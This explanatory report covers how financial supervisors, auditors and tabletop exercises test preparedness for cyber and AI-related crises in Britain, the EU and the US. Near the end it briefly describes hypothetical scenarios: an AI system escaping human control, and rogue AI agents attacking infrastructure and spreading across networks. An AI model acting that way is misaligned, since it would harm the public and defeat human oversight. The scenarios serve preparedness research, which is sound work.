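Forecasts about recovery cannot be checked until something fails or somebody arranges a test. Financial supervisors regularly arrange stress tests, which are calculations or live trials of whether an organisation or sector keeps working under a specified severe scenario. Many have a pass mark, so an organisation can fail even if its managers are confident.

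### From scenario to remedy

A supervisor chooses a scenario that is severe but plausible, such as a deep recession or an attack that corrupts a bank's records. The bank then identifies the loans, systems and suppliers that the scenario would affect. It either calculates the consequences or tests its response on real equipment. The supervisor compares the result with a pass mark, and a bank that falls short has to fix the problem, for instance by raising money or building a backup system.

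The best-known stress tests measure capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Suppose a bank has £14 billion of capital and £100 billion of loans, adjusted for risk, and the pass mark is 7%. If a recession costs it £5 billion, its capital ratio becomes:

(14 − 5) / 100 = 9%

The bank passes, but if the recession costs £8 billion, its capital ratio falls to 6% and it needs another £1 billion of capital. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the Bank of England concluded from that year's capital test that British banks could go on supporting the economy in much worse conditions than it expected. But a bank with enough capital to survive a severe recession could still lose a database and be unable to tell customers how much money they have.

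Tests of continued service therefore use a different pass mark, the impact tolerance, which is the longest disruption that a firm or its regulator has decided is bearable. PYMNTS's *BoE Urges UK Payment Firms to Upgrade Operational Resilience* quotes a Bank official explaining how payment firms set one. They identify the services whose failure could threaten financial stability, then decide how much disruption each could suffer before it posed that threat. In 2021, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for threats to the entire financial system, set a tolerance for payments as a whole, which is that the system should be able to make payments on the day they are due.

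Restoring a service quickly may not be enough to meet such a deadline. Suppose a bank has 600,000 payments to make by 6 p.m. and can process 100,000 an hour. Its systems fail at 9 a.m., before it has sent any, and staff restore them at 2 p.m.:

payments made by 6 p.m. = 4 hours × 100,000 = 400,000

The other 200,000 payments are late, although the outage lasted only five hours. To pass, the bank must either restore its systems by noon or be able to process 150,000 payments an hour after the outage.

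In 2022 the Bank of England tested a scenario in which a fault made the data in a retail payments scheme unreliable. Its *Thematic findings 2022 cyber stress test* supports the earlier view of the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) that hurrying to recover by the end of the day could sometimes do more damage than missing that deadline. For example, a bank that restarts with corrupted records might pay the wrong people. The FPC revised its tolerance for disruption after the test.

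The 2024 test simulated a suspected cyberattack on the settlement of transactions between financial firms. According to the news site FIN, it had three versions: a suspected attack, a confirmed attack and a longer one. The participants were good at modelling scenarios but did not fully understand the FPC's tolerance or how disruption to their own operations could cause wider instability. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025) adds that these transactions can be so complex and specialised that customers have no other provider to switch to.

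Neither test produced a list of firms that passed or failed. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes the programme as exploratory. The Bank invites the most important firms in rotation. Those that choose to take part model the effects themselves and discuss their responses in workshops. This format may encourage frankness, but it also lets a firm that expects to do badly decline the invitation.

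### Authorised attacks and a recovery test

CBEST, the British regulators' programme of authorised cyberattacks, is designed to find weaknesses that banks don't know about and so can leave out when they model attacks themselves. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector* explains that an accredited outside company simulates attacks based on current threats. The company tests whether an intruder could get past the firm's defences and disrupt important services, and how well staff detect and respond to the intrusion. The firm uses the results to plan improvements. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasts this with the American emphasis on tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a crisis.

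CBEST tests keep finding basic security problems. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* again stressed the routine security practices that prevent many common incidents, and American Banker reports that the 2025 results still showed gaps in firms' basic defences. Rowe's *Bank of England on cyber defences* quotes regulators' warning that quick fixes often leave "underlying weaknesses unaddressed".

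These repeated findings don't prove that CBEST fails to get weaknesses fixed, because the weaknesses may be in different firms each year. The regulators could settle this by retesting the same firms and publishing the share of earlier weaknesses the firms had fixed.

Testers also have to stay within legal and ethical limits. They can show that an intruder could have reached a bank's records, but they can't destroy the records to see how long the bank takes to rebuild them.

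The European Central Bank (ECB) tested recovery more directly in 2024. In its scenario, an attack had got past every defence and damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. All 109 participating banks answered a questionnaire and supplied documents, and 28 also had to carry out a real recovery test and receive a visit from supervisors. According to The Paypers' *ECB cyber resilience stress test reveals banks strengths and gaps*, banks had to show that they could activate their recovery plans, restore data from backups, agree a response with critical suppliers, get the affected areas running again and learn from the experience.

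The ECB found that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. It urged banks to meet their own recovery targets, assess their dependence on critical suppliers and estimate what an attack would cost them. The ECB gave each bank feedback and used the findings in its yearly supervisory review, but the results did not affect how much capital a bank had to hold. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has also required selected financial firms to undergo authorised attacks, normally at least every three years.

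The ECB's evidence is much stronger for the 28 banks that tried out their recovery plans than for the other 81. But those trials came before the models that made AI a central concern for regulators in 2026.

### The dispute over AI-specific tests

In Britain, members of parliament began the argument over AI and stress testing. On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the finance ministry and the financial regulators, published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). According to Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount*, the committee concluded that a "wait-and-see" approach by the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) exposed the public and the economy to serious harm. More than three-quarters of British financial firms were already using AI. Meg Hillier, the committee's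 chair, said she was not confident that the financial system was prepared for a major AI incident.

The committee wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks driven by AI. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, had told the committee that such a test would be valuable. One fear is herding, in which trading systems all respond to bad news by selling at once. The committee also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of 2026. Designation would give financial regulators powers over suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system.

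On 1 April, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the "wait and see" description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She pointed to several years of surveys, meetings with firms and guidance on managing models. She agreed that stress tests were useful for understanding AI and offered to include AI in the Bank's existing programme, but did not promise a separate test. The Bank was analysing a range of economic and market outcomes from AI to make sure its wider stress tests covered them, and was working to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. It was also developing simulations with foreign counterparts of when AI trading agents might herd.

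Breeden also wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, although the risk could grow quickly. The following week, Anthropic's launch of its Mythos model drew attention to a different risk, attackers' use of AI. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, thought Anthropic might have discovered how to "crack the whole cyber risk world open".

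The parliamentary committee published the replies on 16 April. Hillier said the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" and directed most of her criticism at the Treasury's delay over critical third parties. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the FCA's reply describes its contact with firms, a facility where they can experiment with AI, a review of AI's long-term effects on retail finance, and a search for new ways to help with cyber resilience. The summary mentions no stress test run by the FCA.

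In May the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI, the most capable models. On the page carrying the statement, the FCA advises firms to make sure they can recover quickly and to consider automated defences that can work as fast as AI-driven attacks.

Bailey (2026) went further on 9 July, in a reply to another letter from Hillier. He wrote that firms should not treat frontier AI as a minor extension of existing cyber threats, and that frontier AI raised the standard for a "severe but plausible" scenario. Future tests would probably have to give more weight to many firms failing at once and to failures spreading through shared suppliers. He warned that even without an attacker, firms might have to install so many security fixes so quickly that mistakes caused outages.

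Bailey also said the Bank was considering whether to require stronger recovery methods. One is a "bare metal rebuild", in which a bank rebuilds its systems from scratch in an isolated environment. Another is a backup facility that provides a minimum service while the main one is down. In October, Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026) reported Breeden's view that banks could no longer assume they could keep attackers out.

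Financial firms seem to share the concern. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that 88% of those answering a survey by the Bank and the FCA expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. It also describes the tests that the Bank confirmed in November. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) covers the system-wide exploratory scenarios, which examine how the responses of many kinds of financial firm affect one another. Together with the Bank's own page on its cyber tests, these accounts give the following position at the end of November 2026:

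| Test or exercise | Scenario | Position |
|---|---|---|
| CORST 2026 | Disruption at a cloud provider and other suppliers | Began in April; findings due in summer 2027 |
| Industry-wide simulation | Disruption at a global cloud provider | Took place in October |
| Exercise for financial authorities | Several frontier AI incidents at once | Due in December |
| CORST 2027 | Disruption involving frontier AI | Planned |
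| System-wide test of private markets | Deep recession, with a fall in the value of AI companies | Due to finish in 2027 |
| Next system-wide test | AI-driven turmoil is one option | No decision |

The regulators have also opened a consultation on cyber resilience guidance, which runs until 26 February 2027. The guidance explains existing requirements and adds no new rules. LBC's *Financial regulators clarify cyber resilience expectations as threats grow* reports that the regulators also published examples of good practice on AI, which are not part of the consultation.

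The Bank has therefore done much to address the concern about cyberattacks, but the committee's recommendation was about market shocks. For those, the Bank has its scenario analysis, its work on herding, and a recession scenario in which AI companies lose value. A fall in AI shares is different from AI agents selling together, though, and the Bank has not yet committed to a system-wide test of AI agents doing so. "Wait and see" was a reasonable description of the Bank's testing, but it understated how much analysis the Bank had done by April.

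### Why the Bank prefers its existing tests

The Bank bases its case on the principle that regulation should focus on outcomes. A late salary causes a family the same trouble whether the cause was a flood, a programmer's mistake or an AI-assisted attack. Bailey points out that the operational resilience rules already assume disruption will happen and concentrate on limiting its effects. A bank that can rebuild its systems in an isolated environment is better protected against all three.

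A separate AI test could also miss combinations of shocks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warns that several weaknesses could cause trouble at once, partly because the financing of AI investment is linking parts of the financial system more closely. A scenario that combines falling AI shares, high interest rates and a cyberattack may be more realistic than one with only the attack. An additional test would also have to be run by the same specialists, who are already dealing with a growing number of software flaws.

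This approach is weak because a broad test can include AI without testing what is new about it. If an AI-assisted attack causes an otherwise ordinary outage, the bank being tested will follow its ordinary plan. To test what Bailey describes, the scenario needs faster attacks, several victims at once and suppliers that are also in trouble. Including these details matters much more than whether the Bank calls the exercise an AI stress test.

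### Ten banks and four places

Suppose ten banks all plan to switch to the same back-up provider if they lose their main computing provider, but the back-up has room for only four. A supervisor who tests the banks one at a time would pass all ten, because each test uses only one place.

All ten banks then lose their main systems on the same morning. Four get backup places and six do not, even though every bank passed its test honestly.

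How likely this is depends on why the banks fail. Suppose each bank has a 5% chance of needing the back-up in a given month, and treat failures in the same month as overlapping. The back-up runs out of room if five or more banks need it:

- separate causes: P(five or more of ten) ≈ 0.00006, or about 1 in 16,000
- one shared cause that stops all ten: 0.05, or 1 in 20

Each bank's risk is 5% in both cases, so the supervisor couldn't tell which case applied by testing banks individually. Attackers would create the second case if they found a flaw in software that all ten banks use.

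The supervisor could find the shortage without a simulation by asking every bank which back-up provider it has and how much capacity it expects, then adding up the expected capacity for each provider. The banks can't easily do this because they don't see one another's contracts. If the total exceeds what the provider can supply, some banks need another arrangement, or the provider needs six more places that will go unused in normal times.

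A cheaper remedy is to agree in advance which banks get the back-up provider's places first. If the four largest banks make 80% of payments, giving them the places would keep most payments moving but leave customers of the other six banks without service, so regulators should make that choice before the crisis. Extra places will not help if the back-up provider runs the same faulty software as the main one.

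Outages at shared providers already disrupt multiple companies at once without any attack. In October 2025 an outage at Amazon's cloud business took Lloyds Banking Group and several other companies offline. A year later, *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks* (King, 2026) reported problems among customers of Barclays, Bank of Scotland, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut. UK Finance, the industry's trade body, notes in *Frontier AI implications financial stability* that a provider could cause similar disruption by shutting down a shared service as a precaution.

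Customers' complaints show that many banks depend on the same supplier, but they don't show how many payments were not completed by the end of the day. CORST 2026 should provide better evidence because it examines this kind of failure. In July, Bailey expected the Treasury to designate the first critical third parties within days, but he warned that some suppliers outside the regime also provide important services to several sectors.

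### Electricity

Electricity grid operators have used a strict stress test, the N−1 rule, for decades. It requires the grid to keep working after the sudden loss of any single large component, such as a power station or a transmission line. Operators repeat the test throughout the day as demand and weather change, so their latest result may be minutes old, while a bank may be relying on a test from the year before.

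On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line in Britain, and a large offshore wind farm and a gas power station lost output almost simultaneously. The combined loss exceeded the grid operator's reserve, so automatic equipment cut off about a million customers to protect the rest of the grid. Engineers restored power within an hour, so a test of the grid alone would have shown a quick recovery. But rail passengers faced much longer delays because some trains could not restart without a technician.

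Testing every pair of failures is much harder than testing every single one. A grid with 100 large components has 100 possible single failures, but the number of pairs is:

100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950

There are 161,700 possible groups of three. When failures are independent, operators can ignore most of these groups because all three members are so unlikely to fail at once. They can't ignore them if an attacker uses AI to search for the most damaging combination. Finance also depends on energy and telecoms, as Bailey notes, so a power cut could take down all ten banks even if each had spare computing capacity.

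### What a pass is worth

A test with a pass mark is some of the best evidence of resilience available before a shock, because it can force a bank to find and fix a specific fault. But a pass applies only to the scenario tested, and it becomes less informative over time. CORST 2026 began in April 2026 and will report in summer 2027. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability. If that gap holds, criminals could be using models as capable as the best of April 2026 well before other banks can read the findings.

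Outsiders also learn little about individual firms' cyber preparedness. The Bank publishes bank-by-bank results for its capital tests, but only general lessons from CBEST and the cyber stress tests. Bailey says that information about a firm's preparedness is supervisory and therefore confidential. Secrecy also keeps the information from criminals, as with the hospitals' forecasts. But it prevents depositors from finding out whether their bank passed, and researchers from checking how well the tests predict firms' performance in real incidents.

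Supervisors could publish more without naming firms. For each scenario, they could report how many firms missed the impact tolerance, by how many hours, and how many had fixed the problem a year later. They could also give independent researchers confidential access to the individual results. After the next large outage, the researchers could then check whether the firms that passed recovered faster than those that failed.

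## Government audits and reviews

Public auditors publish much of what they find, whereas bank supervisors keep most individual results confidential. In Britain and the United States, auditors have examined how governments use AI and how well departments protect the computer systems that AI-enabled attackers would target. National plans for an AI crisis seem to have had far less scrutiny.

A good result in one of these areas is weak evidence of good results in the others. A health ministry could approve every AI tool its staff use and patch all its own computers, but still have no plan for many hospitals losing their records at once.

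### How governments use AI themselves

Auditors have written most about governments' own use of AI. An early review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, found that 20 of 23 federal agencies had about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI in total, and made 35 recommendations. GAO also has a framework of good practice for designing, deploying and monitoring AI systems, which its auditors can assess agencies against.

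GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines the Pentagon, which reported 378 uses of AI that February. In 2022 the Pentagon listed 64 efforts to help it use AI lawfully and safely. According to Military Times (2026), GAO found that 29 were incomplete in April 2026. The office overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council for solving problems across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

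The figure of 29 is hard to interpret because it counts appointing an official and developing a new testing tool equally. The auditors' survey of ten officials working on ten AI projects is more specific. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously once it was in use, and a commander can't stop a faulty system quickly if nobody is watching it. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten out of 378 is too few for a general estimate.

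The principles come from a 2021 memo, and the director of the review told KJZZ that they are not a formal instruction. GAO notes that under a new strategy from January 2026, responsible AI now means using models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. The Pentagon wrote the criteria for its own audit and can change them, and its current leaders may no longer want to finish everything on the 2022 list.

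The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) Office of Inspector General audited the 82 AI uses that the department listed as operational, using rules that came partly from outside the department (*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, 2026). Of these, 73 had started without an authorisation to operate, which is a senior official's formal decision to accept a system's security risks. Two of the other nine lacked the required documents, so only seven of the 82 (about 9%) had both the authorisation and the documents.

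This shows that managers had no assurance that the 73 systems were secure, not that the systems are easy to break into. A lack of assurance is probably cheaper to fix than weak security.

The inspectors also found that the department had met four of the seven federal requirements they checked. It had appointed a chief AI officer, written a compliance plan, and published an AI strategy and a list of its AI uses. It had not updated its general policies, written a policy on generative AI, or introduced the minimum safeguards for AI that affects matters such as people's safety or access to services. The deadline for those safeguards was 3 April 2026, just after the inspectors finished their fieldwork, though they discussed their results with officials later that month. A readiness ranking that checked only for a strategy and a person in charge would have missed these gaps.

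Even the figure of 82 is uncertain, because the inspectors could not verify that the department's list of AI tools was complete. The department compiles the list once a year by asking the people responsible for the tools to report them. The USDA Office of Inspector General warns that relying on self-reporting can create "a false sense of security" and leave the IT department unaware of tools that staff use. Such lists also go out of date quickly. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024. At that rate, a complete list would cover less than half of the AI in use a year later.

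### The systems that attackers would target

Audits of government cybersecurity are also fairly common, and most of what they examine would matter even if attackers had no AI. In January 2025 Britain's National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, published a report on the government's cyber resilience. Computer Weekly's *NAO* describes its main findings:

- Independent assessors had examined 58 critical IT systems by August 2024 and found significant gaps, including several basic controls at a low level of maturity.
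- Departments were using at least 228 outdated "legacy" systems in March 2024, and the government did not know how vulnerable these were to attack.
- For 120 of the 228, departments had no fully funded plan to fix the problems.
- One in three government cybersecurity jobs was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24.

The auditors found that the government had not improved fast enough to meet its aim of making its key organisations much harder to attack by 2025.

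The figure of 228 provides some of the data for an indicator suggested earlier, the share of essential systems past support, but calculating the share also requires the total number of systems. If departments ran 1,000 systems, 228 would be about 23% of them, but if they ran 10,000, it would be about 2%.

The auditors left out the National Health Service and local government, although one of their examples of serious harm came from the health service. In June 2024, attackers hit a company that supplied blood tests and other pathology services to hospitals in south-east London. Two hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. An auditor who checked only central government's own computers would not have found the weakness that affected these patients.

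The assessments of the 58 systems came from GovAssure, a programme the government set up in April 2023. Before then, departments rated their own cybersecurity in a yearly security review. Under GovAssure, they still assess themselves first, but independent reviewers then check their answers.

Keeping both the self-assessment and the independent review is useful because comparing them shows how accurately departments judge their own defences. If departments claim that 80 of every 100 required controls are in place and reviewers can confirm only 50, officials know that departments overstated their defences by 30 percentage points on those systems. Officials could then be more sceptical of claims about systems that no outsider has reviewed, although departments may be more careful with their critical systems than with the rest. If the government published the average difference each year, readers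 could also see whether departments were becoming more honest or better informed about their weaknesses.

Self-assessment can cover thousands of systems, while outside reviewers examine a few dozen. The people who run a system also often know about faults that an outsider would miss, and they are more likely to report them if doing so brings money for repairs instead of a reprimand.

American auditors can give a clearer verdict because federal agencies have a pass mark for information security. USDA Office of Inspector General (2025) rated the Department of Agriculture's security at level 3 overall, "consistently implemented", although one area had reached level 5. The White House budget office requires level 4, "managed and measurable", so the auditors called the department's security ineffective and made 26 new recommendations. These maturity levels describe how well an organisation manages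 its security, but not how long the department would take to resume payments to farmers after an attack.

Progress in Britain has been slow. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of members of parliament, questions officials about the National Audit Office's findings and makes its own recommendations. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) summarises an update that the committee received in May 2026 from the top official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department had finished work on one recommendation, about digital skills, but had postponed five others because of limited resources and a reorganisation. One of the five, a reliable method for measuring what legacy systems cost to run and repair, moved from January to autumn 2026, and central tracking of the money for repairs was delayed by the same amount.

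A postponement from January to autumn is at least seven months. AISI's upper estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capability is also seven months, so criminals could have gained the abilities of January's best closed models during the delay. The delay affected only the measurement of the old systems, which departments would still have to replace.

### Who checks the plans for an AI crisis?

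A national plan for an AI crisis would set out who takes charge, which powers they can use and how they would contact the companies involved. Researchers outside government have written most of the published reviews of such arrangements.

In 2024, Akash Wasil and colleagues examined whether the US federal government could detect, prevent and respond to three emergency scenarios: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign power steals a powerful model, and users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Their description of the government is now partly out of date, but the method is still useful because a reader can ask which agency would find out first in each scenario.

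*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reviews preparedness after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. It looks for three capacities: awareness of new risks, the ability to change policy quickly, and readiness to contain an incident. It calls the plan an ambitious foundation but a "high-level blueprint" that leaves open who would carry it out and with what authority. Technical expertise is concentrated in a few companies, which share information with the government voluntarily and may share less as the drawbacks of transparency grow.

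CNAS recommends contingency plans for specific AI scenarios, regular exercises with companies, and a process for learning from each incident. It argues that these would protect innovation, because a disaster could set back American AI much as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power. The recommendations aren't yet specific enough to audit against. For instance, "build stronger interconnectivity" between agencies would have to become something like a requirement that the agencies can reach the right company's engineers by phone within an hour, at any time of day.

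Think tanks are independent, so they can criticise ministers freely. But they have no legal right to see government plans, so they can't rule out that a secret plan exists.

A British parliamentarian asked in February 2026 what assessment the government had made of the risks of advanced AI systems. Narayan (2026), a technology minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government was taking a long-term, science-led approach, and cited its National Security Strategy and AISI's research. He gave Parliament nothing it could check, and named no crisis plan or test of one. The question didn't ask for either, so the omission is weak evidence that they are missing.

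The Treasury Committee's report on AI in finance is the nearest parliamentary equivalent, but it covers only one sector. In summer 2026, the National Audit Office's *Cross-government* page listed recent and planned work that included a guide for organisations using AI, a review of risk management in government and a review of preparedness for the early stages of pandemics. None of the listed work was an audit of AI crisis plans. Outside government, the Institute for Government's comment *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (December 2026) discusses what Andy Burnham's government could do about the risks of AI. The comment is only advice, and ministers don't have to give its author access to their files.

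### How auditors judged readiness for a solar storm

Auditors can examine plans for an AI crisis before one happens. The National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) deals with another shock that is rare and hard to predict. In 1859 an eruption on the Sun caused a magnetic storm on Earth that disrupted telegraphs. A similar storm today could disrupt flights for weeks, cause local power cuts and interfere with satellites. In 2025 the government estimated the chance of a severe event within five years at 5–25%.

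The auditors held about 40 interviews, reviewed more than 400 government documents and observed officials' meetings. They found that the government had never decided what it was trying to achieve. Its 2021 strategy made 12 commitments but set no target for resilience and did not state how much disruption would be acceptable. The government therefore could not tell whether its spending, including the £6.7 million budget for its forecasting centre in 2025–26, was enough. Gandhi and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to judge Australia's resilience without a baseline.

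The auditors then checked whether each sector had a plan. In 2023 the energy department had asked for summaries of the response plans for 14 sectors and received six. Only the aviation summary described planning specific to space weather, while the others described general plans or plans for power cuts. The electricity sector also had some planning specific to space weather.

National Audit Office staff had no objection in principle to general plans, which can be good enough, but pointed out that nobody had checked whether the plans would work in a solar storm. An ordinary storm can also cut off power and stop trains, but forecasters can predict it further ahead and identify the regions most at risk. Between 18 and 96 hours ahead, they can estimate when a solar eruption will arrive, but they can judge its strength reliably only about half an hour before it does. A plan to move repair crews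 into the threatened region is of little use if nobody can identify that region beforehand.

Auditors could apply the same check to a cyber plan, for instance by asking whether a hospital's ransomware plan would still work if forty hospitals called the same outside specialists at once.

The interviews also revealed gaps in responsibility that no published document would show. Solar particles can damage computer chips, and since August 2023 officials had been unable to find a policy team willing to take on that part of the risk. Until 2025 the energy department had the equivalent of half a full-time employee coordinating the whole subject. The science department then took over and raised this to two, but during the handover the main steering group appears not to have met for almost a year. The Pentagon's council on responsible AI lapsed similarly. An AI emergency could also leave no department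 clearly responsible, for example if a commercial AI agent caused failures in hospitals and banks at once.

The auditors criticised the government for relying on a single worst-case scenario, since real events sometimes exceed a plan's assumptions, and recommended testing several scenarios. They also noted that officials had only talked through the response and had never run a full simulation with local emergency services.

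A simple calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose a plan would fail in three of ten plausible scenarios, and officials pick the scenarios to test at random. The chance of finding at least one failure is:

- one scenario: 3/10 = 30%
- three scenarios: 1 − (7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8) ≈ 71%
- five scenarios: 1 − (7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6) ≈ 92%

Testing a crisis plan against five similar scenarios is less useful than testing it against five different ones, because a plan that survives one of the similar scenarios will probably survive the rest. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) describes a set from the Government Office for Science that officials could start from. The scenarios explore plausible futures for AI, so departments would have to add a specific emergency to each before using them to test a crisis plan.

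### Old findings and missing standards

Their access allowed auditors to discover that a steering group had stopped meeting and that nobody would take responsibility for damaged chips. An outsider comparing strategies could not have discovered either problem. But careful investigation takes time, so the evidence is often several months old when auditors publish it.

| Audit | Evidence | Published | Age of evidence at publication |
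|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's use of AI | Posts filled in February 2026; efforts completed by April 2026 | October 2026 | 6–8 months |
| Department of Agriculture's use of AI | List of AI uses for 2024 | May 2026 | At least 16 months |
| British government's cyber resilience | Legacy systems in March 2024; critical systems assessed by August 2024 | January 2025 | 5–10 months |
| British resilience to space weather | Interviews from June to December 2025 | March 2026 | 3–9 months |

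A nine-month delay matters little for solar storms, because it doesn't make them stronger, but it matters more for cybersecurity, because attackers' tools may have improved by the time readers learn that a system was vulnerable.

Findings about staff and responsibilities stay relevant for longer, often because nobody acts on them. In December 2023, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported that the Pentagon could not fully identify which of its staff worked on AI, and recommended a timeline for doing so. A year later, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the Pentagon's AI office was late in producing an AI policy and a plan for carrying out its AI strategy. In October 2026, GAO asked Congress to order the Pentagon to set a timeline for identifying and managing its AI workforce. The Pentagon has agreed to GAO's newest recommendations, but auditors can't force it to carry them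 out.

Auditors can also mistake compliance for capability. If the Department of Agriculture authorises all 73 remaining AI uses by the end of the year, its next audit will look much better, even if officials simply signed the forms. The department will be safer only if they examine each system properly and fix the problems they find. Inspectors could check this by choosing ten newly authorised systems at random and asking what officials changed or refused before signing. If the answer is nothing in all ten cases, the authorisations are probably weak evidence that the department is safer.

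Audits of AI crisis plans are probably scarce partly because there are few standards to audit against. The Pentagon had a list of 64 efforts and the Department of Agriculture had federal rules, so auditors could count what was missing. There is no comparable list for an AI crisis. Mengesha and colleagues' set of capabilities could become one, but it is still at the pilot stage.

The space weather audit is a useful precedent because it reported the lack of a standard as a finding. Auditors could do the same for AI now by asking ministers how much disruption they would accept, which department is in charge, and which sectors have checked their plans against an AI-enabled attack. Ministers might respond by setting a target they already meet, so auditors should express any target in terms of its effect on the public. A plan that would leave some hospitals on paper charts for ten days might satisfy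 an official checklist, but ministers would find the ten days harder to defend in Parliament.

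## Exercises that simulate AI crises

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their response to a crisis without carrying it out, as British officials did for a solar storm. Since June 2024, researchers and government agencies have run at least 28 tabletop exercises about AI. Their main use is to show what people do when a decision is urgent and the facts are unclear, which an auditor can't learn by reading a plan.

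### How a "Day After" exercise runs

Twenty-three of the 28 exercises used a format that RAND developed in the early 1990s to study the spread of nuclear weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes how more than 200 people from Washington's defence community, including officials, congressional staff and journalists, advised an imaginary president. Groups of 6 to 12 began on "the day of" a critical change in the nuclear situation and moved on to "the day after" somebody had used a nuclear weapon. They then went back months or years to "the day before" and asked what policies could have prevented the crisis or limited the harm. At each step they wrote the president a decision memo.

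The researchers had considered a questionnaire, but thought the answers would depend too much on its wording and that percentages would look more precise than they were. They had also considered a game with opposing sides, but each game might have gone differently, making the groups hard to compare. In a Day After exercise, every group faces the same second day, whatever it decided on the first.

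RAND's current version takes two hours and needs no preparation. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, set out the steps:

1. Ten to 16 participants take the roles of senior members of the US National Security Council and speak for their departments. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting.
2. An expert briefs the group on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future and answers questions.
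3. The group discusses its aims, considers options that its "staff" has prepared, and recommends a response to the president.
4. The expert returns with new information, usually bad, and the group decides again.
5. In a debrief, the facilitator asks participants what they now think of their first decisions. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis.

After the exercises, RAND analysts compare the notes from several sessions. They look for the judgements that decisions depended on and the capabilities and plans that participants wanted. The notetakers record what participants ask for and what their discussion implies they need, so some recommendations are the analysts' own inferences.

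### A model the government had paid for

RAND Europe, AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, ran three of these exercises with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played members of the Cabinet. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) presents the findings.

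The scenario concerned FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had received public money and political support. Criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks. In the first turn, ministers could at least pressure the developer. In the second, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so pressuring the original developer no longer helped.

Participants spent time arguing about what they were facing, because nobody had agreed in advance when a series of attacks becomes a national crisis. They also could not independently assess FlowGPT, so they had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so ministers couldn't decide what to protect first.

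The government's support for FlowGPT made it harder to act against the developer, because doing so meant admitting a mistake and damaging a company that the state had treated as a strategic asset. But Shamir and colleagues suggest that funding and purchasing also give governments leverage to demand information. A ministry could, for example, refuse to pay for a model until outside testers had examined it. This would not affect the open-weight competitor, which had no obligations to the government.

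Participants found specific advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than a general public warning or silence. For example, a hospital can act on an instruction to disconnect a particular login system immediately, but it can't do much with a request to be vigilant. Participants didn't settle whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. International negotiations were too slow to help during the simulated crisis.

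The officials' wish for independent technical expertise is credible, but it also suits AISI, one of the organisers, whose work on American and Chinese models shows that a state can build this expertise. Running the same scenario in Britain would be a fair test of whether ministers with access to AISI's results use their time better.

### Rogue agents and an engineered virus

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out and are spreading through networks around the world.

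Smith and colleagues ran the exercise four times from spring 2025. The groups favoured very different responses depending on whom they suspected. Participants considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for instance around Taiwan. If AI agents had escaped control, the United States would quickly need China's help to stop them from spreading, which it could hardly ask for if it were also preparing to fight China. Participants found some actions that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

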